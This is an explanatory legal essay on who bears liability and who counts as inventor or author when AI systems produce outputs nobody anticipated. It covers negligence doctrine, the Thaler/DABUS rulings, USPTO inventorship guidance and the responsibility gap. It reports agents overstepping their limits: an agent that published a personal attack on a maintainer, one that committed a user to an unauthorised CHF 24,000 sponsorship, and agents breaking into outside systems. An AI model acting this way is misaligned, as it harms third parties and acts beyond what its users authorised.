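# Who is responsible for AI outputs that no developer anticipated

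## What it means that nobody anticipated an output

An unanticipated output is something an AI system produces or does that no developer, deployer or user specifically had in mind. It may be welcome, like a new toothbrush design, in which case lawyers ask who owns it, which in practice means asking who the inventor or author is. It may also injure someone, and then they ask who must pay. Both questions require finding a human to whom a court can trace the result, which is harder when nobody expected it.

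### How a trained model differs from a written program

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A tax program follows those rules to fill in a form, and when it fills in the wrong box, an engineer can usually find the faulty rule. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use form-filling programs like this as their example of software that people can treat as a plain tool.

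*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defines a model as a complex mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs. Developers choose the function's general form, which contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, but they don't write the function out themselves. They run a training procedure that changes the numbers little by little until the outputs score well on some measure. Developers first train the models behind today's chatbots and agents on an enormous body of text, including much of the internet, and the measure is roughly how well the model predicts what comes next. Later rounds use narrower data, or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

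Developers choose the data, the objectives and the tests, but the model's behaviour emerges from training. They cannot determine that behaviour just by inspecting the trained model's weights. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, reports that researchers have reverse-engineered small networks and made some progress with larger ones. However, a single unit in a large model often encodes several unrelated concepts, and nobody has found a lasting solution to this problem.

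Developers can still predict some of a model's behaviour, and researchers have begun to measure how much. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, writes that AI systems act in ways "neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable" by those who develop or deploy them, and the word "entirely" allows for some foresight. Abungu adds that developers partly cause the unpredictability themselves, because they often choose accuracy and efficiency over a system they could interpret, and deliberately give up direct control so that agents can work alone.

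An agent here is a model-based system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment form. Abungu borrows a 0-to-4 scale of autonomy from the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. At level 3, a person sets the overall objective and the agent works out how and when to pursue it. At level 4, the agent writes and runs its own code without human prompting. Models also commonly pick among possible next steps partly at random, and Mukherjee and Chang stress that small differences early in a task can send two runs in quite different directions. An agent with only three options at each of ten steps has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, possible routes through its task.

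### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains the model, the deployer puts it into a product or service, and the user gives it tasks. One person or firm can hold more than one of these roles. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its proposed code was rejected. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the person running the agent had reportedly let it hunt for bugs, propose fixes and write a blog with minimal prompts, and had not read the post before it went out. That person was both deployer and user, and had presumably not trained the underlying model.

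The division matters because developers, deployers, and users know different things. A developer has the test results but does not know what people will later ask for. A deployer knows the setting, including which tools the agent can reach. A user often knows only the task. Yao describes the resulting gap, in which the developer cannot predict which particular falsehood a model will produce in reply to a novel request, and the user cannot predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction.

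The AI system itself cannot be held liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares it to a dog, which in law is an object that can injure people but cannot bear responsibility for doing so. In California, AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously. Yao observes that the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility among the people involved.

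### What a court asks

Someone whom an AI system has hurt can sue in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs such as careless injury. Negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, is the most general tort claim, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Abungu supplies a case on which to try it. An agent that controls the devices in a house switches on the electric stove while the resident is asleep. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and the resident suffers burns and smoke inhalation. To win against the developer, the resident must prove five things:

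1. Duty: the developer owed the resident a legal obligation to take care.
2. Breach: the developer did less than a reasonable person in its position would have done, for instance by releasing the agent with no check on appliances that can start fires.
3. Factual cause: the resident would not have suffered the injury but for that failure.
4. Proximate cause: the injury has a suitable connection with what made the conduct careless. In the version that law students learn from Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general type.
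5. Damage: the resident suffered a loss that the law recognises, here the burns.

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected harm of that kind. Abungu traces foreseeability through three of the five elements of negligence in American case law: duty, breach and proximate cause. Harm can be foreseeable even if the defendant did not anticipate it. An engineer who never thought about fire can still lose the case, because the court considers what a reasonable engineer would have thought about.

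Whether the harm counts as foreseeable then depends a good deal on how specifically one describes it. The resident's lawyer will describe a household agent that started a fire, while the developer's lawyer will describe the unusual chain of computation that ended at the stove and argue, quite possibly correctly, that no one could have foreseen it.

Other bodies of law put different questions:

- Strict liability is liability that does not depend on proof of carelessness; the textbook defendant is a contractor who blasts with explosives.
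- Product liability makes businesses that make or sell products answer for injuries from defects in them, in some cases strictly, though Ramakrishnan notes that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.
- Patent inventorship belongs to the person who conceived the invention, and conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing.
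- Copyright authorship belongs to the human being whose creative choices produced the expression, so that the US Copyright Office looks at how much creative control a person had over it.

An inventor, then, must have had the specific thing in mind. A negligent defendant need not have had anything in mind at all.

### Four things that can be unknown

People who call an AI output unanticipated may mean any of four things, and the differences carry legal weight.

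Saying that nobody anticipated an output may mean that nobody knew exactly what it would be. Nobody who asks an image generator for a lighthouse can say beforehand what the picture will look like, since it depends on the wording of the request and on random noise. But Mukherjee and Chang point out that the system's action, making a picture, is perfectly predictable. The same can be true of falsehoods. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had made up. Nobody could have named those opinions in advance, but it is now common knowledge that a chatbot may invent a citation.

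Sometimes people know what goal an AI is pursuing but not how it will pursue it. Yao retells a *New York Times* report of March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman, who had not thought of buying access, said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

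A developer may also not know that its model has a capability. Anthropic did not explicitly train its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that these skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". A capability or tendency that appears in a trained model without anyone having designed it is usually called emergent behaviour. Anthropic's staff found the skills by testing and at first released the model only to a limited group, so the developer knew about them before outsiders used the model. A developer in that position can hardly claim that it did not anticipate the skill, though it may still not anticipate where an agent uses it. This problem became concrete in 2026, when developers reported that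 their agents had broken into outside systems.

Finally, the kind of harm may be unknown, as when somebody suffers a type of injury that no one had connected with the product. This is the hardest case for a rule based on foreseeability, and clear real examples are hard to find. In a 2018 column for Communications of the ACM, the law professor Ryan Calo listed some instances of emergent behaviour: a Twitter bot that threatened a fashion show in Amsterdam with violence, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was denying the Holocaust within hours of its launch, and the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. The two chatbots' wording was a surprise, but it is fairly obvious that a talking machine could produce alarming or offensive speech. Calo had to invent a case to isolate an unforeseen kind of harm.

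### The car in the garage

Calo's column is mostly reassuring. American judges have long dealt with new machines, and Calo expects them to handle ordinary crashes of driverless cars without much trouble, by making the company pay when a product it sold to move people safely crashes.

In the invented case, one manufacturer's driverless cars have an excellent safety record. The cars are hybrids, with a petrol engine and a battery. The designers give them the objective of greater fuel efficiency and let them experiment with how their systems operate, within the rules of the road and passengers' expectations. About a month after the cars go on sale, the software in one of them determines that the car runs more efficiently overall if it starts the day with a full battery. It therefore runs the engine overnight in the garage to charge the battery, and the exhaust kills everyone in the household.

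In Calo's hypothetical lawsuit, the designers of a driverless car say they knew it might crash, or run out of fuel and strand its passenger, but never imagined "in their wildest nightmares" that it might kill people by carbon monoxide poisoning. Calo thinks this defence could succeed even under strict liability, because courts still require that the defendant could foresee at least the category of harm. He cites a 1954 Washington decision about blasting. A demolition company pays when the vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, but not when they cause the mink on a neighbouring farm to eat their young.

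Calo told the story slightly differently at a conference that spring. In the version that Legal Newsline's *Self-driving cars, thinking machines will test limits of tort law* reports, the car has already learned to always start the day with a full battery, and one night the owners forget to plug it in. Their mistake becomes one of the causes, and a defence lawyer would mention it. The manufacturer's main answer is still that it did not foresee "the entire category of asphyxiation".

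The example assumes that the death was unforeseeable, which is the hardest point to establish. People have long known that an engine running in a closed garage can kill, and a judge might well find that a reasonable maker of cars that can start their own engines would have thought of it, even if these designers did not. The example is still useful because it separates things that are usually mixed together. The makers chose the objective, allowed the experiments, and knew that the car could run its engine, but they did not foresee how the software would get to a full battery or the kind of death that would result.

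Now suppose that the same software, experimenting in the same way, had found a charging schedule that saved a tenth of the fuel and hurt nobody. The manufacturer would want to patent it. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) discusses both beneficial and harmful surprises. It mentions that Gillette reportedly fed parameters into a program called a "Creativity Machine" and got back a patentable improvement in toothbrushes. A few pages later, it considers a household robot that does its job in an unexpected way and severely injures someone, leaving a victim but no perpetrator. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) treats artistic works and physical injuries as parts of one problem, which is how to distribute rights and responsibilities among human beings when a machine's behaviour is emergent. This was easy enough with simpler tools. According to Mukherjee and Chang, inventorship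 traced to human conception, authorship to human creative direction, and liability to the decisions of the humans operating the tool. If no human had the output in mind, it is unclear whether anyone owns it or is responsible for it.

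## Court and patent-office rulings on AI inventors and authors

Courts have ruled on ownership mostly in cases brought by Stephen Thaler, an American technologist. He filed patent applications in many countries for a food and drink container with a fractal shape and a beacon that flashes to attract attention, and named DABUS, a machine he had built, as the inventor. He also tried to register the copyright in a picture produced by another of his machines. He lost almost everywhere, but on narrower grounds than that AI cannot invent.

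### What counts as conceiving an invention

In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which the US Patent and Trademark Office wrote for its examiners, collects the case law on conception. An inventor needs "a specific, settled idea" that solves the problem, and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The idea is complete once a person of ordinary skill in the field could use it to make the invention without extensive research or experiments. Since courts cannot inspect an inventor's mind, they look for a detailed description.

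Much of this wording comes from *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories*, a 1994 decision by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome thought that AZT, an existing compound, might treat AIDS. They could not test it against live HIV in human cells, so they sent a sample to researchers at the National Institutes of Health, who found that it worked. By then the company had drafted a patent application. Barr, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the government researchers were joint inventors.

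The court rejected that argument for five of the six patents. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had the whole treatment in mind before the test results arrived, and an inventor does not need to know that an idea will work. The sixth patent covered using AZT to raise a patient's count of T cells, a kind of immune cell. The court sent that patent back for further proceedings because the company had not clearly shown that its scientists had this effect in mind before the outside researchers reported it.

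Sometimes, though, nobody can form a definite idea of an invention until an experiment succeeds. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), a dispute over the gene for a hormone that stimulates red blood cells, the Federal Circuit held that a scientist who knows only what a gene does has not yet conceived it. Conception came only when someone had isolated the gene and could say what it was. Lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, where "reduction to practice" means making the invention work. People who use AI to search for drugs or materials will often be in this position, because they know what they want but not what it will turn out to be.

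### Accidental discoveries

Patent law does not require an inventor to have planned the result. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened the valve on a cylinder of refrigerant gas and nothing came out. He had the cylinder sawn open and found a waxy white powder, now known as Teflon, which he tested and then patented. Congress later wrote into the Patent Act that how an invention was made does not count against its patentability.

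However, someone has to recognise an accidental invention for it to count. In *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974), a dispute over a new form of the antibiotic ampicillin, the Federal Circuit's predecessor stated that an accidental and unappreciated duplication does not defeat the patent of the person who first recognised what the invention was. A chemist who makes a new compound by mistake has therefore not invented it until they realise that it is new. That realisation is the mental work that conception requires, and the chemist does not need to understand why the compound behaves as it does.

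Recognition may not be enough if the person did not help produce the thing. American law has a separate patent for new plant varieties, open to whoever "invents or discovers and asexually reproduces" one. Walter Beineke found two old white oaks of unusual quality growing in a yard, reproduced them and applied for plant patents. In 2012 the Federal Circuit ruled against him because he had not contributed to creating the trees. The USPTO applies the same rule to plants that breeders develop with the help of AI, so the inventor must have helped create the plant as well as recognized that it was unique. The rule rests on the wording and history of the plant patent statute, so it does not directly apply to a machine or a chemical. Still, a person who picks a promising design out of an AI system's output somewhat resembles both Plunkett, who at least filled the cylinder, and Beineke, who found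 the trees already grown.

### Thaler's patent applications

Thaler's earlier "Creativity Machine" reportedly helped Gillette with its toothbrush. He has said that it also produced an invention he patented in 1998 under his own name, and nobody at the patent office asked whether a machine had invented it. With DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), he instead claimed that neither he nor any other person met the traditional criteria for inventing the container or the beacon, according to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022).

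The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit gave that word its ordinary meaning, a human being, and noted that the Act's oath requirement refers to the inventor as "himself or herself". The court did not consider whether a machine can conceive anything, and it set aside the question of inventions that people make with AI assistance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

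The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under a different statute, the Patents Act 1977, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). According to the court's summary of its judgment, an inventor under the Act must be a natural person. The court also rejected Thaler's fallback argument that he owned DABUS and so owned whatever it invented. He had relied on accession, the doctrine under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf, but the court held that an invention is not tangible property, so ownership of it cannot pass in this way. Finally, because Thaler had named no person as inventor and had shown no other right to apply, the patent office could treat his applications as withdrawn once the sixteen-month time limit had expired.

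The Supreme Court was unanimous, but the Court of Appeal had split. Lord Justice Birss, in dissent, thought the Act only required an applicant to state honestly who he believed the inventor was, and that Thaler had done so. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, said the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and that he had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

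The European Patent Office had refused both applications two years earlier. In decision J 8/20, its Legal Board of Appeal held that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. Thaler had offered an alternative form that named no inventor and stated that he held the rights as the owner and creator of DABUS. The Board refused this too, because the right to a European patent must come from an inventor. It found nothing in the case law to stop a machine's user or owner from naming himself as the inventor.

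Thaler won once in Australia, in 2021, when a single judge of the Federal Court held that an AI system could be an inventor, partly because the Australian statute does not define the word. Five judges reversed that ruling in 2022, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) points out that the British Act, by contrast, defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". It adds that the British justices thought it entirely proper to take Thaler's statements at face value, while the Australian High Court had not. The five Australian judges had also remarked that nobody in the litigation had explored whether the invention had a human inventor.

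South Africa granted a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the named inventor. Its patent office checks that the forms are in order but does not examine the substance of an application, so the grant is weak evidence of what South African law requires. The patent is also of little use as a basis for filing in the United States. Applicants there can normally claim the date of an earlier foreign application, but the USPTO refuses the claim if that application names an AI tool as the sole inventor. According to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), if the foreign application lists an AI system alongside a person, the US application must leave the AI system out.

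More recent rulings differ on whether Thaler can be the inventor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in June 2024 that only a person can be an inventor, but it let Thaler name himself, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The judges reasoned that no existing system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so an applicant can always find a human who influenced the result enough to be named. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court likewise refused to accept DABUS as the inventor in June 2025 but accepted Thaler. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected his application in January 2025, holding that the Japanese statute covers only inventions by natural persons and leaving any change to the legislature.

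A person qualifies as an inventor much more easily under the German reasoning than under the American test. Someone who sets up a system and starts it running has certainly influenced the result, but may not have had a settled idea of what it would produce. By his own account, Thaler had no settled idea of a fractal container.

### The American guidance of 2024 and 2025

Hardly anyone follows Thaler in naming a machine. The ordinary applicant used an AI system, names a person, and wants to know whether that person did enough. In February 2024 the American patent office tried to answer with a test borrowed from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about who had invented an artificial lens for the eye. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) sets out the three Pannu factors. A joint inventor must:

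1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when one measures it against the full invention;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art.

Under the 2024 guidance, examiners were to ask whether the human had contributed significantly in this sense, much as they would if the AI system had been a human colleague. Only presenting a problem to an AI system might not make someone an inventor, but building a prompt around a specific problem to draw out a particular solution might. Designing or training a system with a specific problem in mind could also count, but merely owning or overseeing one did not. Recognising an AI output as an invention was not necessarily enough, particularly if its properties and use would be obvious to anyone skilled in the field.

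In November 2025 the office withdrew all of this. In its public notice of the new guidance (2025), the office presents the change as carrying out a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The legal reason is that the Pannu factors determine which of several people count as joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so when one person works with an AI system there is no joint inventorship to analyse. The third factor, in its original wording, requires a person to have done more than explain things "to the real inventors", and someone working only with a chatbot has no other inventors to explain things to. The factors still apply among the human members of a team, whatever tools the team used.

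For a person working alone with AI, the office returned to the ordinary conception test, which requires the person to have known every feature listed in the patent claim. Suppose a chemist asks an agent for a battery electrolyte that survives at minus 40 degrees, and the agent returns a formula with four ingredients in stated proportions. The chemist had a goal but did not know the formula. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists, by contrast, already knew which drug they would give and for what disease. If they had only asked the government laboratory to find something for AIDS, and the laboratory had come back with AZT, they would have lost.

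The USPTO's new guidance on AI-assisted inventions seems stricter than its 2024 approach, under which a significant human contribution could be enough even when the machine supplied the rest. AIPPI's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* reads it the same way: an invention that an AI system produces by itself has no inventor unless a human forms the definite and permanent idea of each claimed feature.

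The practical effect may be the reverse. The office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, accepts that they "generate ideas", and presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. The chemist can sign the form, and an examiner will usually ask nothing further. A challenge is likely to come years later, if at all, when a competitor accused of copying the electrolyte argues that the patent names someone who did not invent it. The guidance would not bind the court hearing that case.

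The guidance also doesn't settle whether the chemist conceives the electrolyte by reading the agent's formula, which gives the chemist a complete and definite idea of it. The guidance quotes an 1853 Supreme Court decision on the telegraph, in which it made no difference whether Samuel Morse got his information from books or from conversation with skilled people. On that reasoning, the agent is another source of information. But Morse combined what he learned into a telegraph himself, while the chemist received a finished formula. Under the older cases, a manager who receives a finished invention from an employee has not conceived it, and it would be odd if replacing the employee with software made the manager an inventor. The older cases probably count against the chemist, but they all involved a human employee who could be the inventor instead. A court that rules against the chemist has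 to accept that the invention has no inventor.

### Copyright and the adopted accident

Copyright law has its own version of patent law's concept of conception. In 1884 the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde, rejecting the objection that a camera only records what is in front of it. The justices held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had given visible form to his own mental conception by choosing the pose, costume and light.

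Thaler's copyright case concerned a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as the owner, and told the Copyright Office that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The office refused to register it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

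The judges concluded from the Copyright Act's provisions that an author must be human. Copyright belongs first to the author, and a machine cannot own property. The term normally runs for the author's life plus 70 years. Authors transfer their rights by signature, and some of those rights pass to a surviving spouse or children. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. Thaler also argued that the picture was a "work made for hire", like an article that a newspaper owns because its employee wrote it, but the judges held that this rule also requires a human author. Late in the case he tried a more promising argument, that he was the author because he had built and operated the machine. The court refused to consider it because he had told the Copyright Office the opposite.

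If he had claimed authorship from the start, his lawyers could have cited *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, a 1951 decision about engravings of old paintings. Judge Jerome Frank held that the engravings, though copies, differed enough from the paintings to have copyrights of their own. He added that this would be true even if the differences were accidents caused by an engraver's bad eyesight or the shock of a thunderclap. An author who hit on such a variation "may adopt it as his and copyright it".

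The idea resembles recognition in patent law, where somebody sees an unplanned result and adopts it as their own. Frank did not need the idea to decide the case, because the engravers had worked deliberately and with skill, so it carries less authority than it appears to. His examples also begin with a person who is already making a work, such as the painter, who had painted the rest of the horse.

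In a January 2025 report on AI and copyright, the Copyright Office accepted that an author need not be able to predict the outcome. Jackson Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land, but he controlled the colours, the layers and the movement of his arm. The office concluded that people who only write prompts do not have that kind of control with current tools. In its view, someone who revises a prompt many times and keeps the best picture has accepted the system's interpretation of the request and has not authored the expression. A person who edits the picture afterwards, or arranges several into a larger work, can still claim copyright in what they added.

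That is an administrative view, and some judges have ruled differently. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings for an AI-generated portrait was its author.

### Britain's rule for works without an author

The United Kingdom has had a different rule since 1988. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. Ireland, New Zealand and Hong Kong have similar rules.

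Nobody has to conceive, recognise or adopt anything under section 9(3). The law picks an owner by asking who set things up. This avoids the difficulty in the American cases, but it creates another, because several people usually set things up. The main British decision is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), about the images on the screen of a coin-operated pool game. The judge held that the person who had devised the game's appearance and rules and written its program had made the necessary arrangements. The player had not, although the player's shots determined which images appeared. (The judge was the future Lord Kitchin, who later wrote the DABUS judgment.)

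It is unclear how that applies to an image generator. The developer trained the model on millions of pictures, the deployer built it into an app, and a user typed a sentence. In the pool game, one designer had drawn every ball and cue, whereas the developer of a general model has no particular picture in mind, and the user's sentence may shape the result far more than a player's shot does. Most commentators expect the user to win in the ordinary case, but no court has had to decide.

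Copyright also normally requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, but these works by definition have no human author. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government proposed abolishing the protection unless respondents could show that it was beneficial. The section was still in force when the consultation closed in February 2025, and repealing it would take an Act of Parliament.

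### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

In September 2026 the developer Anthropic announced that its agents had found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a long run of repeating DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) attributes the discovery to the agents, working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery is a good case for the conception test because the company published how the search ran.

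*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the scientists gave the agents one research brief, which was to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, without human input. They gathered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

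During a side investigation, an agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the scientific literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. They then found in the laboratory that the virus produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeat array. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

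On these facts there is nothing to patent yet, because American law does not allow patents on naturally occurring DNA and requires an invention to have a known, practical use. If ART turns out to edit genes, and Anthropic wants to patent an engineered version whose main components are the enzyme, its partner protein and the array, the question will be who conceived that combination.

The scientists who wrote the brief wanted a new reverse transcriptase system of some kind. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs find only features someone has specified in advance, and that they wanted to see whether language models would notice anomalies that no one had specified. Their plan to look for something unanticipated was clearly a research plan, not conception of ART.

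The agent that spotted the repeats cannot be an inventor, even though what it did is unusually close to what patent law requires of a human. In the accidental-discovery cases, a machine or a reaction produces something odd and a person notices it. Here the agent also did the noticing, and it checked whether anyone had described the pattern before. Yoon and colleagues support this account with the session transcripts and trace the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

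The first people to read the report formed a definite idea of the three components on reading it but, like the chemist with the electrolyte, would face the objection that they received the idea complete. The scientists who ran the laboratory tests have a better claim if the patent covers something that only the tests revealed. Under *Burroughs Wellcome*, testing someone else's finished idea does not make the tester an inventor, but nobody had a finished idea of how ART might edit genes. Whoever works that out and designs the engineered version is the most likely inventor. That would follow ordinary practice in biology, where the person who finds a strange stretch of DNA is often not the person who turns it into a tool.

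This account relies on Anthropic's own description of how little its scientists did, which others dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his own unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), drawing on CNN's reporting, states that he had used Claude extensively and kept drafts of his dissertation on a private account. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that the researchers who object say they have studied these structures since 2022. Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the work and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on considerably more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase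 "autonomous discovery" suggests. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Newsroom America's digest of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations.

Other biologists doubted how much the agents had contributed. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had changed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data.

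The published record supports Anthropic on the narrow point that no person pointed the agents to these repeats during the run. It contains less about the months before the run. Building the system that ran the agents took expertise, and so did choosing reverse transcriptases, a family in which earlier researchers had already found useful tools. That work would amount to a settled idea of ART only if one of the scientists already suspected that such arrays existed, and no evidence of that has come out. If Mestre's account is right, his group conceived the combination first. That might not help the group much, because since 2013 the United States has generally given the patent to the first inventor to file, and unpublished drafts do not normally block someone else's application.

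Anthropic's publicity would conflict with any future patent application. The company gets more credit for its model if the scientists did little, but a scientist must have contributed a good deal to qualify as an inventor. Thaler faced the same conflict between publicity and a patent, and he chose publicity.

### What the courts have not decided

None of the courts that heard Thaler's cases investigated how the container, the beacon or the picture came about. The British patent office accepted his statement that DABUS was the inventor, and the justices decided the appeal on that basis. The American judges did much the same. If a different applicant brought evidence that a person had guided the machine, or that nobody had, the DABUS rulings would be of little help to a court in deciding what that evidence proved.

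The judges were also interpreting particular statutory words, such as "individual" in the American Patent Act, which legislatures can change. NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) quotes Lord Kitchin as saying that the appeal did not concern whether machine-generated advances should be patentable, or whether the meaning of "inventor" ought to be expanded. The courts refused Thaler an exclusive right, which usually means that anyone may use what he sought to protect. None of these cases involved an injury. If a DABUS beacon had dazzled a driver and caused a crash, the injured person would have sued under tort law. The judges had no reason to consider whether it should matter in such a suit that the beacon had no inventor.

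## Arguments for and against applying the conception test to liability

If a DABUS beacon dazzled a driver and the driver sued Thaler, Thaler could reply that he has told patent offices around the world that no human conceived the beacon, and that nobody should blame him for something he never thought of. This defence would be weak if he had built the beacon and switched it on, because by then he would have known what it was. The defence suits the owner of an AI agent better, because an agent can act before anyone knows what it is about to do.

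### The transfer argument

In general form, the defence runs like this:

1. A person earns credit for an output, as its inventor or author, only if that person had it in mind.
2. Blame should follow the same rule as credit, so a person is to blame for a harmful output only if that person had it in mind.
3. Nobody had this output in mind.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for it.

The transfer argument applies the conception test, a test for ownership, to liability. Few lawyers would make the argument so bluntly, but the designers in Calo's garage story come close when they say they never imagined carbon monoxide.

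The argument is valid, but its claim about credit, though roughly right for patents, is too strong even there. Roy Plunkett did not have Teflon in mind when he opened the cylinder, and he got his patent by recognising what he had found. If recognition counts for credit, it should also count for blame. A company that learns that its household agent switches on stoves at night, and leaves the agent running, has recognised the output about as fully as Plunkett recognised his powder. Applying the patent rule faithfully would therefore excuse the company for a fire that happened before it learned of the behaviour, but not for one that happened afterwards.

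The case for applying the conception test to liability depends mostly on the claim that blame should follow the same rule as credit. The claim has some appeal, since it seems unfair to blame people for bad luck if they would get no praise for good luck. Parts of the law also work this way. A murder conviction, for example, requires proof of a guilty state of mind. If an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody wanted it or knew of it, then probably nobody is guilty of any crime that requires intent. But negligence law covers people who meant no harm, and almost no negligence claims would succeed if claimants had to show that the defendant had the harm in mind.

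### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), reached a similar conclusion without mentioning patents. He starts from the ordinary view that the operator is responsible for the results when a machine works as described in its manual, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. The manufacturer transfers control of a machine to the operator by explaining in the manual what it will do.

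No manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts about their action and can choose freely among alternatives. He argues that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine has enough knowledge or control to meet these conditions. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does.

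One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually settle into an efficient pattern, but cannot predict what it will do on a given morning. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child. Calo's later example of a hybrid car is much like this one. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its designer cannot remove them all without stopping it from learning.

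The argument works like the transfer argument, but it requires advance knowledge instead of an inventor's idea, and it also requires control. Both depend on the level of description chosen. In a footnote, Matthias rejects the reply that a manufacturer can predict its lifts statistically, knowing for example that 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance, because a statistic is no guarantee against an error. But most of what careful people know about danger is statistical. A bus company can't say which of its drivers will crash this year, but it is still expected to check the brakes. If statistical knowledge counts, the gap includes only harms of a kind that nobody could have predicted.

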